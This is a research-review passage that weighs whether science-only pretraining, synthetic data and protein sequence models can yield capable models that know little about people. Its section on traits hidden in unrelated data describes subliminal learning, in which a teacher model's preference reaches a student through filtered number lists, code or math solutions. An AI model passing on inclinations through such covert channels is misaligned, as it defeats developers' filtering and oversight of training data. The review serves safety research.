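A general vocabulary breaks unfamiliar words into fragments. BERT splits "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces, and a typical biomedical sentence becomes about a quarter longer. Gu and colleagues argue that this wastes part of the model's capacity. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the second recipe had the PubMed vocabulary and did no better than the first.

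With vocabulary and compute held equal, the model trained only on PubMed scored 1.1 points higher. Nearly all of this lead comes from two small datasets, one with 140 test questions and the other with 20 test sentence pairs, so it is weak evidence that general text did harm. The half-compute model is better evidence that general text didn't help. It had as much PubMed training as the second model and no general training, and it scored about the same.

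Newer general models have narrowed or reversed the gap. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, continued training ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on biomedical text. Their best model of about BERT's size averaged 78.0 on 11 tasks, compared with 77.0 for PubMedBERT. Most of the difference comes from a single task with long clinical documents. PubMedBERT can take in only 512 tokens at once, compared with 8,192 for ModernBERT. On the other ten tasks they average 79.5 and 79.6. ModernBERT's general training data also included scientific literature, so its success isn't due only to ordinary prose.

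### Galactica

Labelling a sentence takes much less ability than solving a problem. The best early test of a text-writing model trained almost entirely on science is Meta's *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). It trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens, of which 83 percent came from papers, 7 percent from code, 6.5 percent from encyclopedias and other reference works, and 1 percent from filtered web pages.

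Taylor and colleagues report these scores on the MATH competition problems:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | General | 5.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | General | 8.8 |
| Galactica | 30 billion | Science | 12.7 |
| Galactica | 120 billion | Science | 20.4 |
| Minerva | 540 billion | General, then mathematics | 33.6 |

Galactica also did well against Chinchilla, with about half the training compute by the 6ND rule. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Galactica scored 41.3 percent when prompted to write out its working and 35.8 percent without that prompt, while Chinchilla scored 35.7 percent. Chinchilla seemed stronger in high-school subjects and others that depend more on memory.

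These results don't show that leaving out the web made Galactica better. Taylor and colleagues also added worked exercises to its pretraining data, including 7,473 school word problems, and these probably account for some of its lead in mathematics. Still, a model trained on almost no ordinary web text could compete with the general models of its day.

Galactica also beat two general models of about 175 billion parameters, OPT and BLOOM, on a set of mostly non-scientific tasks. This is slightly worrying for a safety proposal that relies on the model's ignorance of people, because training on papers evidently gave Galactica a good deal of general ability.

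### Why later specialists started from general models

Minerva, in the last row of the table, is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the largest version was trained on only 26 billion additional tokens. Galactica's entire training run used 17 times that many, yet it scored 13 points lower. But Minerva was also 4.5 times as large as Galactica, so we can't attribute its lead to the general text alone.

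Other mathematical models also started from general ones. *ProofNet* (2023) describes training the general model Pythia further on a collection of mostly mathematics papers and formal proofs. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model predicted such text better than the original 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia (perplexity 3.47 against 3.62). *Llemma* (2023) describes a model built from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of mostly general text and then on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. The Llemma team trained the 7-billion-parameter version on another 200 billion tokens, 95 percent of them from Proof-Pile-2. This mathematical stage made up about 7 percent of the model's total training tokens.

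These examples show that a general model improves at mathematics when it trains on more mathematics. To find out whether the general stage helped, one has to compare the model with one of the same size trained from scratch, as *Code Llama* does. Its continued model matched the from-scratch model's final loss about halfway through training, which saved 240 billion tokens.

What this implies about cost depends on who pays for Llama 2:

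- A developer who already has Llama 2 needs about 260 billion more tokens to reach that loss.
- A developer who can't use Llama 2 needs 500 billion, or 1.9 times as many.
- A developer who would have to train Llama 2 first needs about 2.26 trillion, or 4.5 times as many as training from scratch.

Restricted training therefore seems to take more resources than starting from a freely available general model, but fewer than training a general model first. This comparison only covers training to the loss that the from-scratch model reached. The continued model reached a lower loss, and matching that from scratch might take far more code.

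### What "from scratch" means

A language model trained "from scratch" starts from random weights, but many such models still train on a great deal of general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a finance model with 50 billion parameters that was trained from scratch, with general text making up about half of its training data. *FinGPT* (2023) puts that model's full dataset at 708 billion tokens and its training cost at $2.67 million.

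*Baichuan-M1* (2025) is a more extreme case. The Chinese company Baichuan describes this medical model as "trained from scratch with a dedicated focus on enhancing medical capabilities". Baichuan trained it on 20 trillion tokens, and the company's curated medical sources total just over 1 trillion. Even with medical web pages added, most of the data was general, and the share of medical text rose only in the later stages of training. The developers consider strong general ability essential to medical ability.

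| Model | Field | Starting point | General text in its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | Biomedicine | Random weights | None |
| SciBERT | Biomedicine and computing | Random weights | None |
| Galactica | Science | Random weights | About 1 percent web pages, plus encyclopedias |
| Code Llama's twin | Code | Random weights | At most 15 percent |
| BloombergGPT | Finance | Random weights | About half |
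| Baichuan-M1 | Medicine | Random weights | Most of 20 trillion tokens |
| Minerva | Mathematics | PaLM | All of PaLM's general data |
| Llemma | Mathematics | Code Llama | Most of Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens |

Only the first four come close to restricted training, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier.

### Mixing field data into a general run

*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the DatologyAI study described earlier, tests the remaining option, including field data in general pretraining from the start. For the mixed models, a collection of 300 million tokens of chemistry, music or proofs made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of pretraining. The ordinary models were pretrained without this collection. Both kinds of model then trained on the collection alone in a final stage.

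Early mixing lowered the final loss by 0.8 percent for chemistry, 1.5 percent for proofs and 2.0 percent for music. These differences are small, but getting them in other ways would take a lot of compute. On proofs, a mixed model with 1 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 3 billion. The mixed model closed 81 percent of the gap to the larger model on music and 23 percent on chemistry.

During pretraining, the general text keeps the model from memorising the field data even after about 33 passes, but in the final stage the held-out loss starts to rise after only about five. Every update in the final stage comes from the same 300 million tokens, so once the model has learned their general patterns, it can lower its training loss further only by memorising particular passages. During pretraining, at least 95% of tokens come from elsewhere, so an adjustment that helps the model recall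 one proof but makes it worse at everything else won't last. The mixed model also enters the final stage with a lower loss, so it needs less further training, which can stop before the model overfits.

The DatologyAI team described this with a scaling law for held-out loss:

L(T) = A·T^(−a) + C + G·T^g

- T is the number of pretraining tokens.
- A·T^(−a) + C is the loss on the field data the model trains on, which keeps falling.
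- G·T^g is the gap between that loss and the held-out loss, which keeps growing as the model memorises.

A larger share of field data makes the first part fall faster and the gap grow faster, so the best share depends on how long training lasts. With music at 10 percent, the held-out loss began to rise at around 70 billion tokens. For longer runs 5 percent was better, and beyond roughly 240 to 280 billion tokens 2 percent was best of the three. With only 3 million tokens of music, early mixing could make the final model worse.

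General text helped less when it was added late. Adding 10 or 20 percent general text to the final stage slowed overfitting, but the ordinary models still didn't catch up with the mixed ones, and the team doesn't know why.

If the text surrounding the scientific data mainly prevents memorisation, it may not have to be general, and any large and varied collection might work. A developer avoiding general data could, for example, spread 300 million tokens of chemistry through a trillion tokens of code and papers from other fields. The study didn't try this, and web text may also teach the model language skills it needs for chemistry.

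### Narrowing the data late in training

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit from filtering data by field. They used classifiers to select 8.4 billion tokens each on law, medicine and accounting from 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. To keep compute equal, they trained each model for either one pass over all the pages or seven passes over one of the selections. They tested the models on Brazilian professional exams, such as the one lawyers must pass to practise.

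The filtered data gave better results in all three fields at every model size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In law, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data reached its best result with 4.3 times less compute than the one trained on unfiltered pages. At 1.5 billion parameters, the filtered model used 1.6 times less. The medical and accounting selections were less pure because the web pages contained little on either subject.

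Every model in the experiment started from Qwen2.5, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 300 times as many as the new stage added. The experiment therefore shows that a model with plenty of general training benefits from a narrow focus at the end, but not how a model would do without that general training.

The rise from 1.6 to 4.3 also has another possible explanation. Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured how much training each model needed to reach its best result. The smallest law model improved for 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes over the selection, while the largest stopped improving after 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes. Malaquias Junior's team takes this to mean that larger models learn more efficiently from specialised data. But Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models also overfit repeated text sooner, which would produce the same pattern.

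*Baichuan-M1* is less favourable to continued pretraining. In preliminary experiments, Baichuan's developers found it hard to improve a finished model's medical skills without weakening its general ones, especially if its training had already included a final stage with a falling learning rate. They suggest that medical language may be too different from ordinary text for continued pretraining to work well. They give no figures for these experiments, and there is no version of their 14-billion-parameter medical model made by continued pretraining to compare it with. The model averaged 72.2 on 22 medical tests, compared with 65.4 for Qwen2.5 at the same size, but the two differ in much more than their starting weights. Weakening general skills also matters less for a restricted model, whose developer wouldn't mind the loss.

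### When to split a general run

A developer who wants several specialists can train one model on everything, copy it, and then train each copy on a different field. Seto and colleagues, whose 16 topic specialists appeared earlier, worked out when to make the copies. With K specialists, a token of shared training improves all K of them, while a token of specialist training improves only one. Splitting starts to pay when

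|∂L/∂D′| = K·|∂L/∂D|

where D is the number of shared tokens, D′ the number of tokens each specialist trains on, and the derivatives measure how much one more token of each kind lowers the loss. With 16 specialists, a specialist token has to be 16 times as useful to its own model as a shared token.

This is only the earliest point at which splitting is worthwhile. With a larger budget, the shared stage should use more tokens but a smaller fraction of the total. Larger models should also split later. For models of 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, by the fitted law, the shared stage should last 340 billion tokens, just under half. The resulting specialists scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on general knowledge and reasoning tests than one model trained on everything. At 2.7 billion parameters, the specialists slightly outperformed a single general model of 6.7 billion.

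An experiment with invented phone books shows that some shared training can help even when fields have no facts in common. Seto and colleagues made two books of 80,000 entries each and gave a tiny model too little training to memorise both. When the books had no entries in common, it worked best to train one model on both for 20 to 40 percent of the training time, then split it into a separate model for each book. The shared stage presumably helped because the model learned the format of an entry once instead of twice. With a much longer shared stage, accuracy collapsed because a single model couldn't hold both books.

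With only one specialist (K = 1), there are no others to share training compute with, which fits Seto and colleagues' advice to train a lone specialist on field data until the data run out. A restricted developer who wanted several specialists could still share compute by training one model on all the permitted science and code, then splitting it into specialists in chemistry, physics and so on. Seto and colleagues didn't test a purely scientific shared stage, so how well this would work is unknown.

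## Can text written by general models replace human text?

A developer who leaves out general text could recover some of its benefits by having a general model write the training data, as in Hassid and colleagues' experiments with contest solutions. Other developers have had general models write whole textbooks and encyclopedic questions. Small models often learn more per token from this synthetic text than from web pages. But the text contains a good deal of indirect human data, and someone has to pay to train the general model.

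### How developers make synthetic text

DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) describes two methods of producing training text with a general model. In the generator-driven method, the developer gives the model a topic and asks for something like a textbook chapter, which the model writes from what it learned in training. In source rephrasing, the developer gives the model an existing document and asks for a clearer version, or for the same information as questions and answers. A program or another model may then filter out poor output, and a new model trains on the rest.

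The main difficulty is variety, because a model given the same request many times writes much the same text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the topic and intended reader from one textbook to the next. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) started from 20,000 topics and included samples of web text in their prompts.

### The phi models

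Both papers come from Microsoft and describe the first models in its phi series. Phi-1, a Python model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on 6 billion tokens of selected human code and under 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5. It solved 29 percent of the HumanEval programming problems, and 51 percent after fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. StarCoder, which is 12 times as large and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 34 percent.

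Contamination may have inflated this result, because in the exercises, as in HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions to match a written description. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for exercises that resembled test problems and ran alternative tests, but they withheld some details of how they generated the data. Spiesberger and colleagues later found that standard filters miss reworded test questions, which strengthens the doubt. The textbooks made less difference than the exercises. In a smaller model, selecting better human code raised the score from 12.2 to 17.7 percent, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1 percent.

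Phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. Its training data was all synthetic except for the human-written code used to train phi-1. Li and colleagues compared it with a model trained on filtered web pages and code, and with one trained on that data plus the synthetic data. All three models had 1.3 billion parameters.

| Training data | School science, ARC-Challenge (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
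|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and code | 32.9 | under 3 | 17.2 |
| Synthetic text and code | 44.4 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| All of these | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.4 |

Adding web pages to the synthetic text made almost no difference in science but raised the mathematics score by 4 points and the programming score by 7. Some of that gain may come from longer training, because the combined model trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5.

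Microsoft put selected web text back into the training data for later phi models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Phi-4 (2024) still credited synthetic data with improving reasoning, but acknowledged that it can weaken a model's grounding in facts.

### Synthetic text alone and in mixtures

Kang and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared training on web pages, rephrased web pages, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of these. A general model with 7 billion parameters wrote the synthetic text.

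Training on model-written textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages, and training on rephrased web pages alone did no better than training on the originals. But with larger amounts of data, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled around 30 percent. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent in small training runs and rose with scale.

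These results are consistent with phi-1.5's high scores. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English and excluded code and mathematics, so their tests favoured models trained on ordinary English. A model can predict news articles badly and still solve word problems. The fivefold to tenfold speed-up is also partly due to the use of unfiltered web text as the baseline, which is weak.

DatologyAI reports similar gains for BeyondWeb, its own collection of rephrased web pages. The company trained models on 60 percent ordinary web text and 40 percent synthetic text, then averaged their scores on 14 tests, mostly of common sense, reading and school science. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb scored 63.7 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for web text alone and 61.1 percent for a mix with NVIDIA's synthetic data. It reached the web-only model's final score 7.7 times faster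 and the NVIDIA mix's 2.7 times faster. The comparison with the NVIDIA mix is the fairer measure of DatologyAI's method, because the company rephrased pages from a carefully selected collection, while the web-only model trained on a lightly filtered one.

Part of the benefit comes from packing more information into each token. In a smaller experiment, DatologyAI used a model only to summarise web pages. Adding the summaries raised the average score from 45.5 to 46.7 percent, nearly as much as adding a large collection of synthetic textbooks and stories, which raised it to 47.1 percent.

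These mixtures have a drawback for restricted training, because most of their text came straight from the web. The share was at least 60 percent in DatologyAI's main comparison and about 70 percent in Kang and colleagues' best mix.

### Models trained only on synthetic text

The French company Pleias went further and removed all ordinary web text. *SYNTH* (2025) introduces a dataset built from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors had marked as essential for any encyclopedia. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a larger version built from 58,698 articles, along with some cookery pages and technical documents.

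Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote roughly 81,000 examples of questions, answers and other tasks. Pleias used these to fine-tune smaller general models, which then wrote roughly 100 questions for each passage, along with reasoning traces and answers. Other programs added arithmetic, editing and creative writing. Pleias trained four models from random weights on the resulting dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, with no separate post-training.

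To test the models' knowledge, the team asked them about 500 of the Wikipedia topics and checked each factual claim in the answers. The last column gives the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The team included Qwen3-0.6B, a general model, for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | 56 million | 180 billion | 16.3 |
| Baguettotron | 321 million | 200 billion | 32.4 |
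| Baguettotron-600M | 594 million | 158 billion | 41.7 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 13.2 billion (1.05 billion active) | 50 billion | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 31.6 |

This test favours the Pleias models because its questions cover the articles they learned from. They trailed Qwen3-0.6B on broader tests, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. That is still impressive, since they trained on at least 180 times fewer tokens than Qwen.

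The Pleias models' knowledge drops sharply outside the articles chosen for their training. When asked about 600 Wikipedia topics outside the collection, the largest model declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for topics inside it. Its accuracy on the claims it did make fell from 82 to 62 percent. A general model with about as many active parameters declined 7 percent of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81 percent. Pleias had taught its models to decline by making a refusal, correction or hedge the right response to a fifth of the training questions.

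The choice of articles largely determined which facts the model learned. That might suit a developer who wants to keep knowledge about people out of a model, but it is less suitable for science, where a model needs many obscure facts. Developers can add such facts later. Pleias fine-tuned its 600-million-parameter model on 460 million synthetic tokens about telecommunications, and the model's score on a test of that field rose from 41.6 to 56.7 percent.

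Programming is a larger gap. Pleias left code out of SYNTH because including it would have delayed the release. In *Baguettotron*, which describes its 321-million-parameter model, Pleias claims an advantage over similar models only on non-code tests. Pleias also says that fully synthetic training can't yet realistically produce a model like GPT-5. The largest of these models has about a billion active parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier science.

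### Does this count as leaving human data out?

Synthetic text carries over some of what its generator learned from the web, and an experiment in *It's All Training* suggests how much the generators contributed. The team trained a second 600-million-parameter model on all of English Wikipedia, about 9 billion tokens, for 17 passes. Even after post-training on conversations and test questions, it averaged 26 percent on the multiple-choice tests, about what guessing would give. The SYNTH model scored 42 percent, although it drew on only a small part of the same encyclopedia. Most of the difference must come from what the general models added, such as questions, explanations and reasoning.

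These additions can include knowledge of people. Li and colleagues gave phi-1.5 the beginning of a sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware. Phi-1.5 wrote that the AI would try to predict what humans were thinking and feeling, then explained theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs. Phi-1.5 had not been trained on web pages, but its synthetic textbooks covered theory of mind.

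A developer could leave such subjects out and ask a general model only for text about physics and chemistry. The model would still choose the examples, and it might explain probability with gamblers or optimisation with a company's profits. It would also write in a human style, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the contest solutions. None of these studies measured how much a model learns about people from synthetic text on purely scientific subjects.

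### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering out every mention of people might not be enough, because models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
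2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change every parameter freely, but 87 percent of the time when training could make only a very simple change to each weight matrix. Training on more lists also strengthened the effect, which matters because pretraining uses far more data than these experiments.

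Cloud and colleagues argued that the student and teacher have to start from the same weights for the preference to transfer. If they do, a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, which can give the student the same preference. If the starting weights differ, there is no reason to expect the two directions to match. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the preference acts as a direction in the model's internal activity, and the part of that direction that affects unrelated data is specific to each model.

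Shared starting weights now seem helpful but not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of any control student. The control students were trained on number lists from a model without the preference. The table gives the results for small Pythia models, and its last row compares Pythia with another design.

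| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 35.3 |
| Order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19 | 0.8 |
| Architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

A restricted model that starts from random weights would differ from its generator in all these ways, so the effect should usually be weak. Tang and colleagues also found that models acquire almost no preferences this way very early in pretraining and become receptive only later. A restricted model could still begin acquiring preferences partway through a long run on synthetic text.

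These experiments mostly test simple preferences, such as those for animals or colours. Knowing how to deceive someone requires much more information than a preference does. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason to worry that a model trained on a general model's output could inherit its inclinations, but it is little evidence that lists of numbers could teach a model human psychology. A model is far more likely to learn that from ordinary sentences.

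### What checking removes

Programs can check whether some synthetic data is correct. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, a computer can run a program on test cases, and a simulator can predict how a molecule will move. Checking removes wrong answers, including facts the generator made up, but the generator's bias toward some correct answers over others remains.

Suppose a generator writes a text x with probability p(x), and let v(x) be 1 if x passes the check and 0 if it fails. After filtering, the probability of x in the training data is

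q(x) = p(x)·v(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all the generator's output that passes. If two solutions a and b are both correct, then q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b). A general model that writes one of them ten times as often as the other will still do so in the checked data.

Subliminal learning can work through this kind of choice. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. The new lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another model family. Any number in the right format was a valid reply, so a checker would have had nothing to reject. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds similar patterns of transfer through worked solutions to school math problems and through Python code, at least when the teacher and student share a base model.

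The more the generator decides, the more human influence remains in the text. SYNTH's arithmetic exercises come from about 3,000 templates. A program changes the numbers and recalculates the answer, but a general model still writes the reasoning. In a formal proof, the checker verifies every step, but the generator may still choose the theorem, the names and the route. A developer could reduce this influence by deleting comments, renaming variables and having a program choose the problems. The most thorough option is to have programs create both the problem and the solution, as some developers do for geometry, so that no general model is involved.

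This approach soon runs into limits outside mathematics and programming. A simulator can check only claims about what it simulates, and most statements in a biology textbook cannot be confirmed by any program.

### Who pays for the generator?

Synthetic data often looks cheap because the calculation starts after somebody has trained the generator. A fuller estimate of the compute for a restricted model is

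C = C_G/K + 2·N_G·T + 6·N·D

- C_G is the compute used to train the generator, and K is the number of models that share this cost.
- N_G is the generator's size in parameters, and T is the number of tokens it reads and writes.
- N and D are the restricted model's parameters and training tokens, as before.

*It's All Training* puts the compute for producing the final SYNTH corpus at 4.4 × 10^21 operations, 164 times less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. That figure excludes the Gemini calls and the training of the generators. One generator, Qwen3 8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule.

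| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Producing the SYNTH corpus | 4.4 × 10^21 |
| Training Baguettotron-600M | 5.6 × 10^20 |

Training this generator took about 3,000 times as much compute as training the 600-million-parameter model. A developer would need that compute only if they had to train the generator themselves instead of downloading it for free.

Generating text adds a smaller share of compute when the model being trained is large. Training 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If an 8-billion-parameter generator processed 6 trillion tokens and generated another 6 trillion, that would add less than 2 percent. Training the generator would add about 16 percent, even if all of that compute were counted against this one model. This is practical if a small generator is good enough, and there is some evidence that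 it would be. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. But rewriting web pages is much easier than writing good explanations of advanced physics. Small general models may also have learned from larger ones, as SYNTH's generators did from Gemini, and the compute for those larger models belongs in C_G too.

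Replacing human text with text written by a general model takes compute, and someone still has to build a general model that knows a great deal about people. A safety plan therefore can't rely on this approach to avoid such models altogether.

A restricted model might instead rewrite its own training data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) took 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document 32 times. Training on both the originals and the rephrased versions was as good as having 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting explanations between the parts of each document raised this to 1.80 times. Llama was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it already had. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same data as the student,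 once there is enough data to train a capable one, but they didn't test this. If such a generator worked equally well on the 1.4 trillion tokens of selected mathematics, code and papers, they would be equivalent to between 2.1 and 2.5 trillion tokens, with no general model involved.

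## Does text improve models of molecules, proteins and genomes?

Most of the models described so far learned from text, even when another model generated it. Biology has a large supply of data that isn't text, including billions of protein sequences in public databases. Models trained on these sequences can predict the shapes of proteins and help design new ones that work in the laboratory. They are the strongest evidence that scientific AI can do without prose, at least when the question and the answer are both sequences or structures.

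### Models that learn without prose

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* describes how it uses an alignment, a table that lines up related proteins from sequence databases. The alignment helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. One part of the network processes the alignment together with information about each pair of amino acids, and a second part turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. Both versions have fewer than a billion parameters.

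Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* explains that the ESM models learn much as BERT does, but fill in hidden amino acids instead of hidden words. Unlike a model that predicts the next token, a masked model can use the sequence on both sides of a gap. To fill the gap well, it has to learn which amino acids depend on one another, and many of those dependencies come from the protein's shape. The model therefore learns about structure without training on any measured structures.

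Evo 2 is trained to predict the next token in DNA sequences. Its developers trained models of up to 40 billion parameters on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, and the models can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without labelled examples.

The newest ESM models are from Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, which trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins to bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the small binding proteins worked, depending on the target, and 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs did. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 passed in 50 percent of cases on a test of how antibodies attach to their targets, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold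 3. The difference is small, but ESMFold2 needed only one sequence per protein, while AlphaFold 3 used alignments.

Training ESMC took little compute by the standards of language models. The largest ESMC model, with 6 billion parameters, took 2.37 × 10^23 operations, according to Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf* model card. That is less than half of Chinchilla's compute and about 1/2,000 of Grok 4's.

Scientists measured the structures that AlphaFold and ESMFold2 learned from, and Biohub's researchers chose the five targets, presumably based on decades of published medical research. The models could work without prose because people had already turned a medical question into a sequence problem.

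### Do larger protein models keep improving?

If sequence models stopped improving at a modest size, developers might need text to make further progress. Whether they stop depends on the task.

Biohub's protein models captured structure steadily better as training compute increased, and were still improving at the largest size tried, 6 billion parameters. Biohub measured this by contact precision. For a protein of L amino acids, it takes the L pairs that the model ranks as most likely to touch, ignoring close neighbours in the chain, and counts how many really do. Better training also made up for smaller size, as the 600-million-parameter ESMC model roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, ESM2.

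For the effects of mutations, larger models often do worse. Researchers usually test this on ProteinGym, a collection of experiments that measured how thousands of mutations change a protein's stability, activity or other properties. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families of models in which medium-sized versions beat the largest:

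| Model family | Sizes that did better | Sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million, 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

arogozhnikov (2026), in a review of recent protein models, puts the plateau at about 1 billion parameters and the decline at about 5 billion. There are exceptions, such as Ankh3, whose 6-billion-parameter version did better overall than its 2-billion-parameter one, though on different tests.

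Hou and colleagues trace the decline to the way researchers get predictions out of these models. A model trained only on sequences has no output for "harmful", so researchers compare probabilities:

S = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

A strongly negative S means that the model gives the mutant a much lower probability than the natural protein, which researchers take as a sign of harm. If a model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability at a position, S is zero for every mutation there. If it gives the original amino acid 99.9 percent and divides the rest equally among the other 19, every mutation there scores −9.85. In both cases, S can't separate harmless mutations from damaging ones. Larger models have a lower loss, meaning they give natural sequences higher probabilities, so they move towards the second case.

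Across 154 experiments, the ESM2 models did best on proteins for which their loss was about 1.2 per amino acid, equivalent to giving the actual amino acid a probability of 0.3. Near this loss, models of all sizes did about equally well. For PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, the 150-million-parameter model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest (15 billion).

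On this account, the plateau comes partly from the scoring method, and the larger models may have learned more than their scores show. Fine-tuning results support this, since larger protein models tend to do better than smaller ones after training on measured mutation effects. arogozhnikov reports this pattern for ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters described in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*. Without such training, performance often peaked at around 3 billion parameters, but with it, performance usually kept rising with model size.

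*Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compares models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved overall and showed no sign of levelling off, but some years' additions made them worse. arogozhnikov describes a related experiment on one protein family, in which a set of laboratory measurements was as useful as a decade of newly collected sequences.

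Small molecules show a similar pattern. *SmilesT5* (Spence, Paige and Osbourn, 2025) trains models on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Teaching the model to identify a molecule's core and its chemical fragments worked better than the usual masked training on all six benchmarks. Increasing the pretraining data from 1 million to 100 million molecules then improved scores on only one benchmark and lowered scores on two. A model with over 2 billion parameters beat the smaller ones on only one benchmark. A well-chosen task helped more here than a hundred times more data, and a program can create such tasks without any prose.

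### Does text help with structure and mutations?

The best systems on ProteinGym combine sequences with alignments or three-dimensional structures. ProSST, one of the leaders, worked best at about 110 million parameters. Evo 2 ranks near the bottom despite its very large training set. So far, developers have improved on sequence-only models mainly by adding other kinds of biological data, which a restricted developer could also use.

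arogozhnikov offers a reason why protein models gain less from scale than language models do. People have already discussed almost every ordinary problem somewhere in writing, so a language model that trains on more text finds more worked examples of the tasks it will later face. A protein database contains no such examples. It records which sequences survived evolution, but rarely says what a protein does or how well it works outside its natural setting. arogozhnikov suggests adding information on function, interactions and physical properties to the sequences. That could be prose, but tables of measurements might serve as well.

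As Carlin points out in a blog post, some ProteinGym tests include experiments in which scientists engineered a protein for a new function, such as binding a new molecule, but the model receives no information about that molecule. Giving the model a sentence that names the molecule might help, but so might giving it the molecule's SMILES string.

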